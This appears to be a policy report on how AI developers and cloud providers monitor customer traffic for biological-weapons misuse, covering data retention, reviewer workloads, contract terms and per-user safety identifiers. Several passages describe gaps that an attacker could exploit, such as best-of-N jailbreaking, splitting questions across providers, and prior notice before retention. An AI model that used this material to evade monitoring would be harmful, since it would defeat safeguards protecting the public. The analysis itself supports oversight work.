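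Google logs everything for up to 30 days when customers use other companies' "Advanced AI" models, which include every version of Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The master-agreement exemption does not cover these models. An approved project can avoid the logging only if the model's developer offers ZDR and agrees to it. A pharmaceutical company with a master agreement could therefore ask Gemini about a virus without creating an abuse-monitoring log, then ask Fable the same question and have Google store the whole exchange. Google gives no biological reason for treating the two models differently.

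Anthropic says that retained data from Google's platform stays there, which is hard to reconcile with Google's requirement to share it. Perhaps Anthropic's software searches the logs inside Google's cloud, since Google states that model developers deploy automated tools on the logged data. Anthropic could then analyze the data automatically without holding it. Neither company confirms this.

In February 2025 a Microsoft employee said that, for models sold through Azure, the company kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days and did not make them available to OpenAI (Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Microsoft's software and staff look for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms, and customers who don't resolve a problem can lose access.

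Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring if they handle highly sensitive data or believe they have no right to let Microsoft store and read it. Only customers with a Microsoft account team can apply, according to Microsoft's data and privacy page. Once Microsoft approves an application, it stores none of that customer's prompts or answers. Microsoft has warned that detection may be less accurate without human review, a drawback that the announcements of the two newer designs do not mention.

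Microsoft tells customers that Azure OpenAI's promises about zero data retention (ZDR) do not apply to Anthropic's models in Foundry, and that Anthropic decides how long to keep the data. An organisation with ZDR for Claude has to create a separate Azure subscription before it can use a Covered Model. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety team even when the model runs on Microsoft's computers. One large Dutch bank forbids the use of Claude through Foundry because Anthropic processes the data.

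### Does the developer need to see the data?

Anthropic originally argued that some misuse shows only across many requests, that finding it requires stored data, and that the developer must therefore have access to that data. It clearly believed this strongly enough to accept a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

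There is good evidence that some misuse shows only across multiple requests, but nearly all of that evidence concerns cyber misuse. Anthropic's examples are espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Its September report on misuse described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI also accepts that some misuse shows only across requests. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

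The same thing could happen in biology. A person could ask about growing a virus one week, stabilising it the next and aerosols the week after, with a plausible reason each time. In 2025, Anthropic took this risk more seriously than OpenAI did. Models have since become much better at biology, which makes Anthropic's view more plausible. But neither company has published a biological case that only cross-request analysis could have found.

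Best-of-N jailbreaking is a weaker reason to store conversations than it looks. If an attacker sends 300 versions of a forbidden question about a toxin and a classifier blocks most of them, the number of blocked requests is itself a warning. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR), so it could notice those blocks without storing the conversations. Stored text matters more when every request gets past the classifier, because there are then no flags to count and only the content can connect the questions.

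Both privacy-preserving designs require someone to store that content. They are described as zero data retention because only the customer, not the AI company, holds the text in readable form. How long the customer keeps it also matters, because a biological weapons project could take months. A system with access to only the last 30 days of content would never cover more than a quarter of a four-month project at once. A 30-day window suits cyberattacks better.

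The weakest premise is that the developer itself must have access. Anthropic has made an exception on Bedrock, where AWS stores, searches and reviews the traffic without sharing the content with Anthropic. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards goes further by letting the customer hold the text. OpenAI says it can use a category and a severity rating to decide whether to act against a customer.

Giving up access makes misuse harder to detect, though. Anthropic itself argues that detection means connecting activity "across time and accounts". If someone asks half their questions through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own platform, AWS has one half and Anthropic has the other, and under AWS's current rule Anthropic cannot put them together. The new designs may have a similar problem when an attacker uses several companies' accounts, because the text sits in separate stores, although OpenAI would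 receive signals from each of them. Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts in its announcement, but doesn't explain how this would work when two customers each hold their own logs.

Developers also lose a source of material for improving their safeguards. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic is not allowed to use conversations stored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train its classifiers. A customer could discover a new way to disguise a question about a pathogen, and Anthropic would learn how it worked only if the customer chose to explain it.

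### What regulated customers object to

Customers in regulated industries had strong reasons to resist the June rule. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected their objections. For every earlier model on Bedrock, inference data had stayed inside AWS, and many organisations had approved the service on that basis. Sharing data with Anthropic meant amending contracts and reassessing the legal basis for each use. Healthcare companies had agreements allowing AWS to handle patient records, but might have none that covered Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the change destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral place between companies and developers.

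Some of the anger was about how AWS introduced the rule. AWS released the setting that allowed sharing in the same minute as the models, without giving customers' security teams advance notice. Organisations could forbid sharing across all their accounts, but AWS mentioned this only in a subsection of the documentation.

These objections apply mainly to sending data to the developer, and AWS's later rule resolves most of them, because an organisation that already trusts AWS with its records does not have to trust another company. The rule does less for customers who don't want anyone outside to read their conversations, since AWS's staff may read them. It also does little for the European organisations that worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies. Farris raised this concern about Anthropic, but AWS, Google and Microsoft are American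 too.

Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers to meet the stricter demand. A group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks took part, and eight of its members spent months working with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys and when a human could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Many of these customers work under rules about who may read legal advice, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information. Their staff already have permission to see this material, so it makes sense for those staff to do the reviewing.

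Encryption with the customer's keys can keep Anthropic's or OpenAI's employees from reading conversations, but the customer still has to trust the monitoring software, which must read the text to analyse it. Such encryption is a big improvement for a bank worried about a curious reviewer, but much less useful to an organisation that objects to any outside company's software reading its records.

### Who can read 5,000 false alarms?

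When real cases are rare, even accurate monitoring produces many false alarms for every real case it catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large customer sends a model 200,000 requests a day, and that one request in 10 million is part of a real attempt to make a biological weapon. If the monitoring catches every real request and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch one real request about every 50 days.

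The customer would get about 100 false flags a day. It would send 10 million requests in 50 days, so a real case would appear about once every 50 days, after roughly 5,000 false flags. If each flag took ten minutes to check, reviewers would spend nearly 17 hours a day on false flags, or more than 800 hours for each real case. Two people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year could not quite keep up.

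A developer or cloud with 100 times as much traffic would still get 5,000 false flags for each real one. It would need about 200 reviewers working each day, but they would see around two real cases a day and could learn to recognize them. The reviewers at a single customer might see seven a year. If only one request in a billion were a real attempt, which seems more likely at a bank, those reviewers would see one about every 14 years.

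Test results can understate the share of a classifier's flags that will be false in ordinary use. About a third of what OpenAI's GPT-5 biology monitor flagged in testing was harmless, but the test contained a great deal of dangerous material. Ordinary traffic contains almost none, so a much larger share of the flags would be false even if the monitor worked equally well.

Cross-request analysis can reduce the reviewers' load by looking for several related warnings before sending a case to a person. Suppose a second automated stage removes 99 per cent of the false flags but misses one real case in ten. The reviewers would then check about 56 false flags for each real case they found, or roughly one false flag a day. One person could easily manage that, but whoever runs the system has to accept that some real cases will never reach a reviewer. Anthropic hopes to have fully automated investigations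 of attacks by 1 January 2027, but its first efforts will deal with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

The reviewers also need to understand biology. A bank's security team can investigate a stolen password, but it may not be able to tell whether a question about how a virus binds to human cells is routine or alarming. A vaccine company has people who could tell, but they may be colleagues of the person who asked. AWS, which reviews flagged Fable traffic on Bedrock, does not describe its reviewers' qualifications. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with biosecurity experts on their safeguards and are probably better placed to judge a hard case, but under the newer designs they see the text only if the customer shares it.

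### When the reviewer employs the suspect

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a hospital's access key and uses it to ask about toxins, the hospital's security team has a strong reason to investigate and can see at once that the requests did not come from staff. The hospital can also deal with a rogue employee, because it knows who the person is and can talk to their manager or suspend them, while an outside developer might know only the customer's name.

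Review by the customer works badly when the people who read the flags share the suspect's aims or depend on the suspect. At a start-up with six employees, the founder may be both the head of security and the person whose questions were flagged. In a state laboratory, the managers who receive the Safety Case may have ordered the work. Even an honest company has reasons to settle a suspicious case quietly, such as protecting its reputation, its contract or a valued scientist. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any requirement that customers report what they find to Anthropic or anyone else.

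Anthropic limits this danger by restricting the system to eligible organisations. Sending flags to the relay account that Anthropic caught reselling access would make little sense, because the relay's operator was the one reselling it. A large bank is a much better candidate to receive flags, but someone building a biological weapon is unlikely to work there. Universities, biotechnology companies and contract laboratories may be the hardest to assess, because they have good reasons to want privacy and a capable attacker might work at one.

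OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI gets a signal even if the customer doesn't want it to, and can restrict the account without the customer's help. But the signal gives only a category and a severity, and a vaccine developer could trigger the biology category every day for legitimate reasons. Acting on every signal would interrupt a lot of good research, while always accepting the customer's explanation would leave the decision to the suspected user's employer.

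For serious cases, OpenAI has kept a stronger power called Safety Retention. It can withdraw ZDR for particular models from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a guilty customer would know when to stop, and OpenAI could not recover conversations it had never stored. AWS and Google have a milder version of this problem, since both may begin by asking the customer for an explanation.

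### What monitoring has found in biology

There is little public evidence that monitoring catches biological misuse. When Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it cited cases of fraud, cyberattacks and stolen credentials, although the system also looks for biological weapons work.

The search in Anthropic's September report found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. This supports the case for retention, because it shows that stored traffic can reveal a research programme that would be hard to recognise from a single request. But it does not show that the same method would find a weapons project, since the purpose of some of the work remained unclear even after human review.

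It is also doubtful that any of this evidence came from Bedrock, because Anthropic did the searching itself and AWS no longer gives it the conversations. Anthropic may have had access to traffic from Google's platform or Foundry. AWS, Google and Microsoft document how they look for abuse on their clouds, but in those documents they don't disclose how many flags their staff review, how many customers they suspend or whether any case has involved biology.

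## What contracts and company commitments bind each party to do

A rule against making biological weapons can bind a company in three ways. A prohibition forbids the company itself to make them. A duty to prevent also requires the company to stop its users from making them. A duty to operate a safeguard requires someone to run a particular protection, such as a filter on answers, whether or not anyone misuses the model. A company bound only by a prohibition complies as long as it never tries to build a weapon, even if it doesn't check what its users ask.

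Prohibitions are the easiest rules to pass along a chain of companies, because copying one into the next contract takes almost no effort. Contract terms that require each buyer to impose the same rules on the next buyer are called flow-down terms.

### How a rule reaches an application's users

A company that builds a research assistant for laboratories on Claude and buys the model through Bedrock has its first contract with AWS. Under the AWS customer agreement, models from other companies count as "third-party content" and may come with separate terms. AWS (2026) adds in its service terms that anyone who uses such a model agrees to those separate terms.

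The separate terms form a second contract, between the customer and Anthropic. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, even though AWS runs the model and sends the bill. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms requires the customer "and its Users" to comply with those terms and with the documents they incorporate, which are Anthropic's usage policy, list of supported countries and service-specific terms. Anthropic can therefore change the rules for a Bedrock customer by editing a document on its website, and the changes normally take effect after 30 days.

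The last step is between the company and the scientists who use its assistant. Anthropic holds the company responsible for everything that happens under its account, but the main terms don't require the company to include the usage policy in its contracts with those scientists. The only notice it must give them is that the model's answers may be wrong.

Some application makers pass AI providers' rules on to their users, because they can lose access to the models if a user breaks those rules. Customers of IPsoft, a software company, agree to follow Google's and Anthropic's terms, and IPsoft says it is "obligated to notify" them that those terms may apply. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is a table of links to policies from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. A scientist who uses a product like this may have to follow rules from several companies she has never dealt with, and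 she seems unlikely to read them.

Cohere, another developer that sells its models on Bedrock, requires more of its customers. It treats any breach by a user as the customer's own breach. The customer must report the breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting the user off. Anthropic's terms require a customer to report a hacked account, but don't require them to report a user who keeps asking about weapons.

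### What the policies forbid

By the end of October 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies explicitly covered biological weapons. The clouds' rules are more general. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) bans illegal activity and anything that would encourage "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm", without mentioning biology.

AWS also has a responsible AI policy, which covers other developers' models. Its only mention of weapons is a ban on using AI for "a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control" (AWS, 2025). That clause is about autonomous weapons. It wouldn't apply to someone using Claude to design a toxin, because that person would be supplying the human control, but the policy's bans on harming people and bypassing safety filters would apply.

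Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services is similar. The April 2025 version forbids any use that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". It has separate headings for terrorism and malware, but none for biological or chemical weapons. Microsoft comes closest to addressing these weapons in the developers' terms that it passes on to customers. Its copy of one set, apparently Meta's terms for its Llama models, cites the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989.

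All of these policies would cover a deliberate attempt to make a weapon, but their wording matters more for dual-use research. A laboratory that studies how a flu virus spreads between mammals is not building a weapon, so a ban on weapons would not apply to it. A ban on "harm" could apply, depending on how the person enforcing it judges the research.

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable block a good deal of legitimate virology, so a blocked request is weak evidence that the customer has broken any rule. Before suspending an account for repeated blocks, a company would need someone to read the requests, which requires the customer's agreement.

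### Anthropic's changed terms on clouds

Anthropic changed its customer terms in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, its *Service Specific Terms* still had no section on Covered Models. The terms stated that, on Bedrock and Google's platform, Anthropic's technology "does not give Anthropic access" to a customer's cloud instance or the content in it.

However, a clause that AWS added to its terms on 9 June already required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to AWS sending their content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. AWS's and Anthropic's terms may not have conflicted in law, because receiving data from AWS is different from having access to a customer's account. But a customer who had read only Anthropic's terms would have misunderstood where its prompts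 were going.

By 27 July, Anthropic had added a Section F to its *Service Specific Terms*. Under it, customers who use a Covered Model agree that Anthropic may keep their prompts, answers and other usage data and "perform safety reviews" on them. The section overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention (ZDR). The terms still state that Anthropic has no access to cloud instances, but that statement is now subject to Section F. When the data comes through a cloud provider, Anthropic processes it on the customer's behalf under a data processing agreement, and the customer must confirm this to the provider.

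This is a big change from Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's platform. Anthropic then monitored compliance with its policy through "usage data", which included the volume of a customer's requests but not their content. It could have noticed that an account was unusually busy, but not that the account was asking about pathogens.

Section F allows Anthropic to keep and review data but does not require it to, so Anthropic could offer some customers zero data retention (ZDR) again in September without contradicting its own terms. This right may have little practical effect on Bedrock. On 1 September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), AWS deleted the clause about sending content to Anthropic, so its standard terms no longer contain the customer's instruction to send it. AWS may have stopped sending the data before then. Google Cloud's terms are still consistent with Anthropic's, because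 Google Cloud tells customers that Section F governs their use of Fable and Mythos.

### Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google put its right to store and review requests into a separate contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. A customer must accept it once for each project, in Google's online console, before enabling any model that Google designates as Advanced AI. The person accepting must confirm that they have authority to bind their organisation, but the software checks only that they hold a particular permission, which comes with the administrator role for Google's AI platform. An engineer who sets up a project could therefore commit a pharmaceutical company to having its prompts stored and read, unless the company has restricted that permission or disabled the models.

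Google's terms describe the storage and review as the customer's own "instruction to Google". This wording makes sense under privacy law, where a company that processes data for a customer generally needs the customer's instructions. But it is an odd basis for a safeguard, because only the customer could complain if Google failed to review the data, and the customer would probably be glad to avoid the review.

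Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* became milder over the summer. The 27 May version allowed storage for up to 60 days. The 30 July version cut this to 30 days and let Google agree to exceptions in writing. The Addendum still prevails where it conflicts with the rest of a customer's agreement.

The Addendum also contains the clearest flow-down clause in any of these documents. When a reseller supplies Advanced AI to a customer who hasn't accepted Google's own terms, the reseller's contract must impose equivalent obligations on that customer. It must also make Google a third-party beneficiary, meaning that Google can enforce the terms even though it didn't sign the contract. Ordinary flow-down clauses don't give the supplier this right, so if IPsoft's customer ignores Anthropic's policy, Anthropic may have to rely on IPsoft to enforce it.

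The clause requires buyers to agree to storage and review, which helps Google find misuse, but it doesn't oblige them to prevent it. It also applies only to resale and supply by Google's appointed partners. The laboratory assistant's maker uses the model in its own product, so the clause doesn't obviously reach the scientists who type the questions. On 16 July Google Cloud (2026) clarified its general service terms on dealing with abuse by resellers' customers, so it was evidently considering this problem.

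### Who must prevent misuse, and who must run a safeguard

AWS's acceptable use policy imposes a mild duty to prevent misuse. Customers may not "facilitate or allow others" to misuse its services, so a company that knowingly lets a user do so is in breach. When AWS decides whether a customer has broken the policy, it may also consider the customer's processes for preventing or finding prohibited activity. A filter would count in the laboratory assistant's favour, but the policy doesn't require one. AWS's responsible AI policy does require safeguards when customers use AI for "consequential decisions" such as medical diagnosis, but these protect the people affected by the decisions and have little to do with pathogens.

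Microsoft demands the most from customers. Their applications must have "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs" that make misuse less likely. Customers must also check for fraud when people create accounts, use strong authentication, test their applications continuously and give people a way to report abuse. These duties apply even if nobody has done anything wrong.

The requirements in Microsoft's code of conduct now apply to Claude as well. Microsoft changed its product terms to make clear that the code covers models Microsoft neither provides nor sells. According to SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, Microsoft extended the code to every model in Foundry in June 2026. A Foundry customer using Claude must therefore run its own controls on text that Anthropic's classifier also checks.

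Both can be useful in a product such as a tax application, where nobody has a good reason to ask about growing a virus. The duty is much harder to apply to an AI laboratory assistant, because its users are supposed to ask about viruses. Microsoft asks for controls against misuse "beyond the application's intended purpose", but someone with bad intentions could stay within that purpose for months. Its code also sets no standard for how well the controls must work.

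Microsoft is stricter about the filters it runs itself. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) expanded its list of limited-access services, for which customers need approval, to include guardrails for "high-risk content" in models it sells directly. The notice doesn't specify whether biology counts as high-risk content. Microsoft also warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring.

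The companies that run the models promise customers very little in return. Under AWS's service terms of May 2026, Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms". Anthropic "may" retain and review data. Neither clause requires the company to run a biological classifier. AWS's technical documentation describes the blocking classifiers on Fable 5, but that is probably not a promise to keep them in place.

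A customer's contract would be a strange place for AWS to promise to run Anthropic's biological classifier, because the classifier mostly benefits members of the public, who aren't parties to the contract, and many customers would prefer fewer refusals. Any binding duty to run it is more likely to be in AWS's agreement with Anthropic, which is not public. Anthropic has described security rules that it imposes on partners, and AWS attributes its human review of Fable traffic to Anthropic's conditions, which suggests that such an agreement covers safeguards.

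| Document | Prohibition | Duty to prevent | Duty to operate a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms on Bedrock | On the customer and its users, through the usage policy | Indirect: the customer is responsible for its account | None in the main terms |
| Cohere's terms on Bedrock | On the customer and its users | Yes: the customer must report breaches and restrict users if told to | Secure login credentials |
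| AWS acceptable use policy | General, on the customer | Partial: the customer must not "allow" misuse | None, but safeguards count in the customer's favour |
| AWS responsible AI policy | General, on the customer | Partial, in the same words | Only for consequential decisions |
| Google Cloud Addendum | Enforces Google's other policies | None; resellers must pass on the terms | Google stores and reviews data on the customer's instruction |
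| Microsoft code of conduct | General, on the customer and its users | Yes | Yes: the customer must control inputs and outputs |

### Who can suspend, inspect or sue

Anthropic may suspend access for the company that makes the laboratory assistant if it "reasonably believes" that any of the company's users is violating the usage policy, for example by repeatedly asking how to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not have to prove the violation, and it is not liable for the company's losses during the suspension. These terms make it easier for Anthropic to act quickly on a suspicion, which is valuable if the suspicion is about a pathogen.

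But Anthropic has no contract with the user. It can suspend the whole company or ask the company to deal with him. On Bedrock, it would also need AWS's help because AWS runs the model.

AWS can suspend the company under its own terms. It normally notifies a customer about prohibited content and allows two business days to remove it. This step suits stored files better than conversations, because a user will already have read an answer about a pathogen by then. AWS can act without notice against illegal content, which would presumably cover a clear attempt to make a weapon. It can also stop listing a seller's product without notice, which gives it some power over Anthropic as well as over customers.

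On Azure, Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models under its own product terms and can withdraw access at its "sole discretion". The terms Microsoft lists for these models do not include OpenAI's usage policy. It is unclear whether OpenAI could require Microsoft to suspend an Azure customer.

No company in the chain has a clear right to inspect the next one's systems. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude. AWS can ask for information about a customer's intended uses, and for copies of software that the customer gives its own users. These powers would help with a careless but honest company, and would be less useful against a dishonest one because the company supplies the evidence about itself.

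Most of the liability falls on the customer. If a third party sues Anthropic because a user broke the usage policy, the customer must indemnify Anthropic, which means defending it and paying any judgment. Anthropic indemnifies the customer only against intellectual property claims. Apart from these indemnities, each company's liability to the other is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

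These terms expose the customer to far more liability than Anthropic. Suppose the laboratory assistant's maker pays $50,000 a year for Claude. If Anthropic's classifier fails and the maker is harmed as a result, it could recover at most $50,000 from Anthropic, and nothing for lost profits. But if one of the maker's users caused an outbreak and the victims sued Anthropic, the maker could owe Anthropic millions. The indemnity shrinks to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's wilful misconduct, illegal conduct or breach of contract, but the terms don't list ordinary carelessness as an exception.

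AWS customers must settle any disagreement about a third party's model with the seller and hold AWS harmless from related claims, even though AWS runs the model and its classifiers on Bedrock.

The indemnity would be worth very little after a biological attack. A small company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from an epidemic, so if Anthropic were sued and lost, it would probably have to pay most of the judgment itself. The contracts also don't bind the victims, who could sue any of the companies. Unlimited liability might still persuade a customer to screen its users, but only if the customer has read the clause and thinks an attack is likely enough to worry about.

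Whoever learns of a breach can usually choose whether to report it up the chain. Cohere's duty to report is an exception, and Microsoft also asks customers to report suspected abuse immediately. AWS's acceptable use policy and Anthropic's main terms contain no such duty.

Reports between AWS and Anthropic are also optional under the public terms. AWS "may share information" about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, as long as the information excludes the customer's content. That wording seems broad enough to let AWS tell Anthropic that it has suspended a customer over suspicious virology work, but it doesn't require AWS to do so. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), AWS added a further permission on 16 June to share metadata with Anthropic from requests made by products such as Claude Code. This was meant to help Anthropic measure how people use its products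 and has no evident connection with catching misuse.

There is little evidence about how often anyone enforces these terms. In 2024 the researcher Kevin Klyman examined the acceptable use policies of 30 developers and found that they rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Anthropic has since published reports on accounts it has banned, including some that involved biology. Cloud providers have similar powers under their contracts, but the contracts don't require them to publish how they use those powers.

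### Whose models the safety frameworks cover

Several of these companies have also published frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing their most capable models for dangerous abilities and holding back any they can't make safe enough. Customers do not sign these documents, and a company can usually revise its own framework. But the frameworks come closer than the customer contracts to imposing a duty to operate biological safeguards, so it matters which models they cover.

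Amazon's framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". A model crosses the framework's threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction if it could guide a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon promises not to release such a model without safeguards, such as input and output filters and a process for fixing jailbreaks. Senior executives must approve the safeguard plan.

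The framework does not apply when Amazon sells Claude models such as Fable 5 on Bedrock. If Amazon trained a model as capable in biology as Fable 5, it would have to test the model against the framework's threshold and might have to withhold it. Amazon's red team did voluntarily help Anthropic strengthen Fable's protections in June, but that work followed a cyber incident.

It is less clear whether Microsoft's and Google's frameworks cover models that other companies built. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the frameworks as setting out how developers will evaluate "their models". That suggests the frameworks apply to models each company has built. But the passages it quotes from the Microsoft and Google DeepMind frameworks define dangerous biological capabilities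 for "a model" or for "frontier AI models" in general, without mentioning who developed them. Microsoft's "high" level, for example, includes a model that gives someone with a general science education meaningful help with a known biological threat.

That wording could be read to include Claude in Foundry or on Google's platform. If Microsoft or Google reads it that way, the company would have to assess a model that another developer had already assessed, and decide for itself whether the safeguards were good enough to sell it. The passages METR quotes from the two frameworks don't describe a procedure for doing so.

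Anthropic's framework is the only published one that clearly applies to Fable on Bedrock, and Anthropic depends on its private agreement with AWS to comply with it.

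## Identifying end users behind aggregators, applications and resellers

A request is traceable if a company can link it to one person and recognise that person's later requests, even without knowing their name. For example, if an AI laboratory assistant attaches the code "user 4471" to every question one scientist asks, the company running the model can see that user 4471 asked about growing a virus in March and about aerosols in May, and can block her.

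An end user's employer and bank know her legal identity, which helps if someone needs to report her to the police or stop her from returning under another account. But even a passport wouldn't show whether she is working on a vaccine or a weapon. To judge that, a company needs evidence about her employer, training and project.

A company only needs to be able to trace requests to a user to block someone persistent or find a pattern across many requests. It needs to know something about a researcher's purpose before it loosens biological safeguards for them. When people use the model through an intermediary, the company running it often has neither kind of information, even though its rules cover everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to cloud customers, customers of authorised resellers and the end users of any product built on Claude, whether or not Anthropic can tell them apart.

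### How OpenAI blocks one user instead of a whole organisation

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an API customer repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to the model. Its real-time checks can still withhold individual answers during that period.

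An application with 20,000 users could lose access to GPT-5 because of one user. To avoid this, it can send a safety identifier for the user with each request. OpenAI suggests hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a code that is hard to convert back. The application has to attach the code every time because the code does not carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's APIs.

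Once OpenAI has a code to act on, it can respond in stages. It may first delay a suspected user's answer while it runs more checks, and withhold the answer if it fails them. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it blocks the code, and every later GPT-5 request with that code returns an error. OpenAI gives "risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity" as its current reason for restricting individual users, so this procedure is specifically about biology, unlike most enforcement rules that AI companies publish. OpenAI wrote the procedure for GPT-5, but its sample code now calls GPT-6.1 Terra, so the procedure presumably covers newer models too.

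OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. An application's main reason to use them is that it could otherwise lose access for all its users. That risk gives an established business a strong incentive but does little to motivate a customer with no other users to protect.

The application also has to stop a blocked user from opening a new account, since OpenAI sees only the code for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises application makers to have users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a code for the session, which identifies only the visit.

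OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistakes are hard to correct. If it wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher, the application could restore her access by giving her a new identifier, but it must not do this for users OpenAI blocked correctly. OpenAI treats cyber misuse more leniently. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it suspends a single user only after human review and warnings, the suspension is temporary, and the customer can ask for access back before seven days are up.

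OpenAI also looks at the recent history of the whole account. In June 2026, OpenAI told users of some GPT-5.6 models that a large number of risky biological requests could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, including requests unrelated to biology. If this works the same way for an application's account, one user could slow down answers for all its other users.

A safety identifier is also useful only within one application. If the scientist uses two laboratory-assistant applications, OpenAI will normally receive two codes that appear to belong to different people. The codes would match only if both applications hashed the same email address in the same way.

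### Safety identifiers on the clouds

The best public evidence on whether these codes reach the clouds comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also runs an API aggregator. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company forwards an application's code to OpenAI's models as a safety identifier, including when the models run on Azure or Bedrock. For Claude models, Vercel sends the code in Anthropic's user ID field, including when the models run on Google's platform, Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. If one provider fails and Vercel sends the request to another, it includes the same code.

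That shows that Vercel sends the codes, but not that the clouds act on them. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS and can use the code directly. On Bedrock, and for OpenAI's models on Azure, AWS or Microsoft would have to do the blocking, and the enforcement they describe is against whole customers.

A code would also be more useful for Fable on Bedrock than for most of OpenAI's models there, because AWS stores all of Fable's traffic and could use the code to link all of a user's questions, not just the flagged ones.

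The aggregator Vercel tells its customers that some providers, including Anthropic, can act against a single user, identified by a code, instead of against all of a customer's traffic. But this is Vercel's account of Anthropic's practice, and Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend the customer entirely. Vercel lists no field for such a code for Google's own models. Google's cloud terms and abuse rules also address the customer, so an application maker using Gemini would probably have to find and remove a dangerous user itself.

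### What an authorised aggregator knows

OpenRouter, an API aggregator, asks for little information when someone opens an account. Its *Terms of Service* allow it to ask for contact details such as an email address. Customers buy between $5 and $25,000 of credit at a time, by card or in cryptocurrency. The terms forbid false identities, but OpenRouter doesn't describe any routine check of identity documents.

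According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, an application can supply a code for each end user. When a model's provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed identity that incorporates this code. Requests without a code share one identity for the whole account, so a block that one person triggers can affect every user of the application. The codes are optional, as they are at OpenAI, and applications have the same incentive to send them.

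An application maker can also register its users with OpenRouter and later mark one as inactive, but this only changes the record, and OpenRouter continues to process that user's requests. A maker that marked someone as inactive after a series of worrying questions about toxins would still have to block that person in its own software.

By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or answers, except to meet legal duties or for some providers' abuse monitoring. It keeps metadata, such as the length of each request, and customers cannot have their activity logs deleted. OpenRouter therefore typically knows which account sent a request but not its contents, while the provider may have the text but not the customer's name. Identifying who asked a suspicious question about a pathogen would mean combining both companies' records.

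The terms make that possible but don't guarantee it. OpenRouter may suspend a customer when a provider asks it to, and may demand information showing that the customer follows the provider's rules. If the customer is an application maker, the investigation then has to extend to the application's own users. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* holds companies solely responsible for violations and allows them to offer the service to their own customers, so OpenRouter may never have dealt with the person who typed the question.

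OpenRouter also buys from many providers, and each has its own rules for keeping data. Since 18 October 2026, for example, Google's logging of flagged prompts has applied to the Google models that OpenRouter reaches through Google's cloud. Some customers use OpenRouter with an access key from their own account at a cloud or developer. The provider can then identify the customer, which makes these requests easier to trace than those billed through OpenRouter.

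OpenRouter may screen what customers send, but it accepts no obligation to do so. In October 2026 it announced that it would check all requests for child sexual abuse material, including those under zero data retention (ZDR). An aggregator can evidently inspect all its traffic in transit without storing conversations generally. OpenRouter does not describe a similar check for biology, which would be harder to build because a virology filter would have to judge whether a new question was dangerous. The automated tools mentioned in OpenRouter's terms look for known abuse material.

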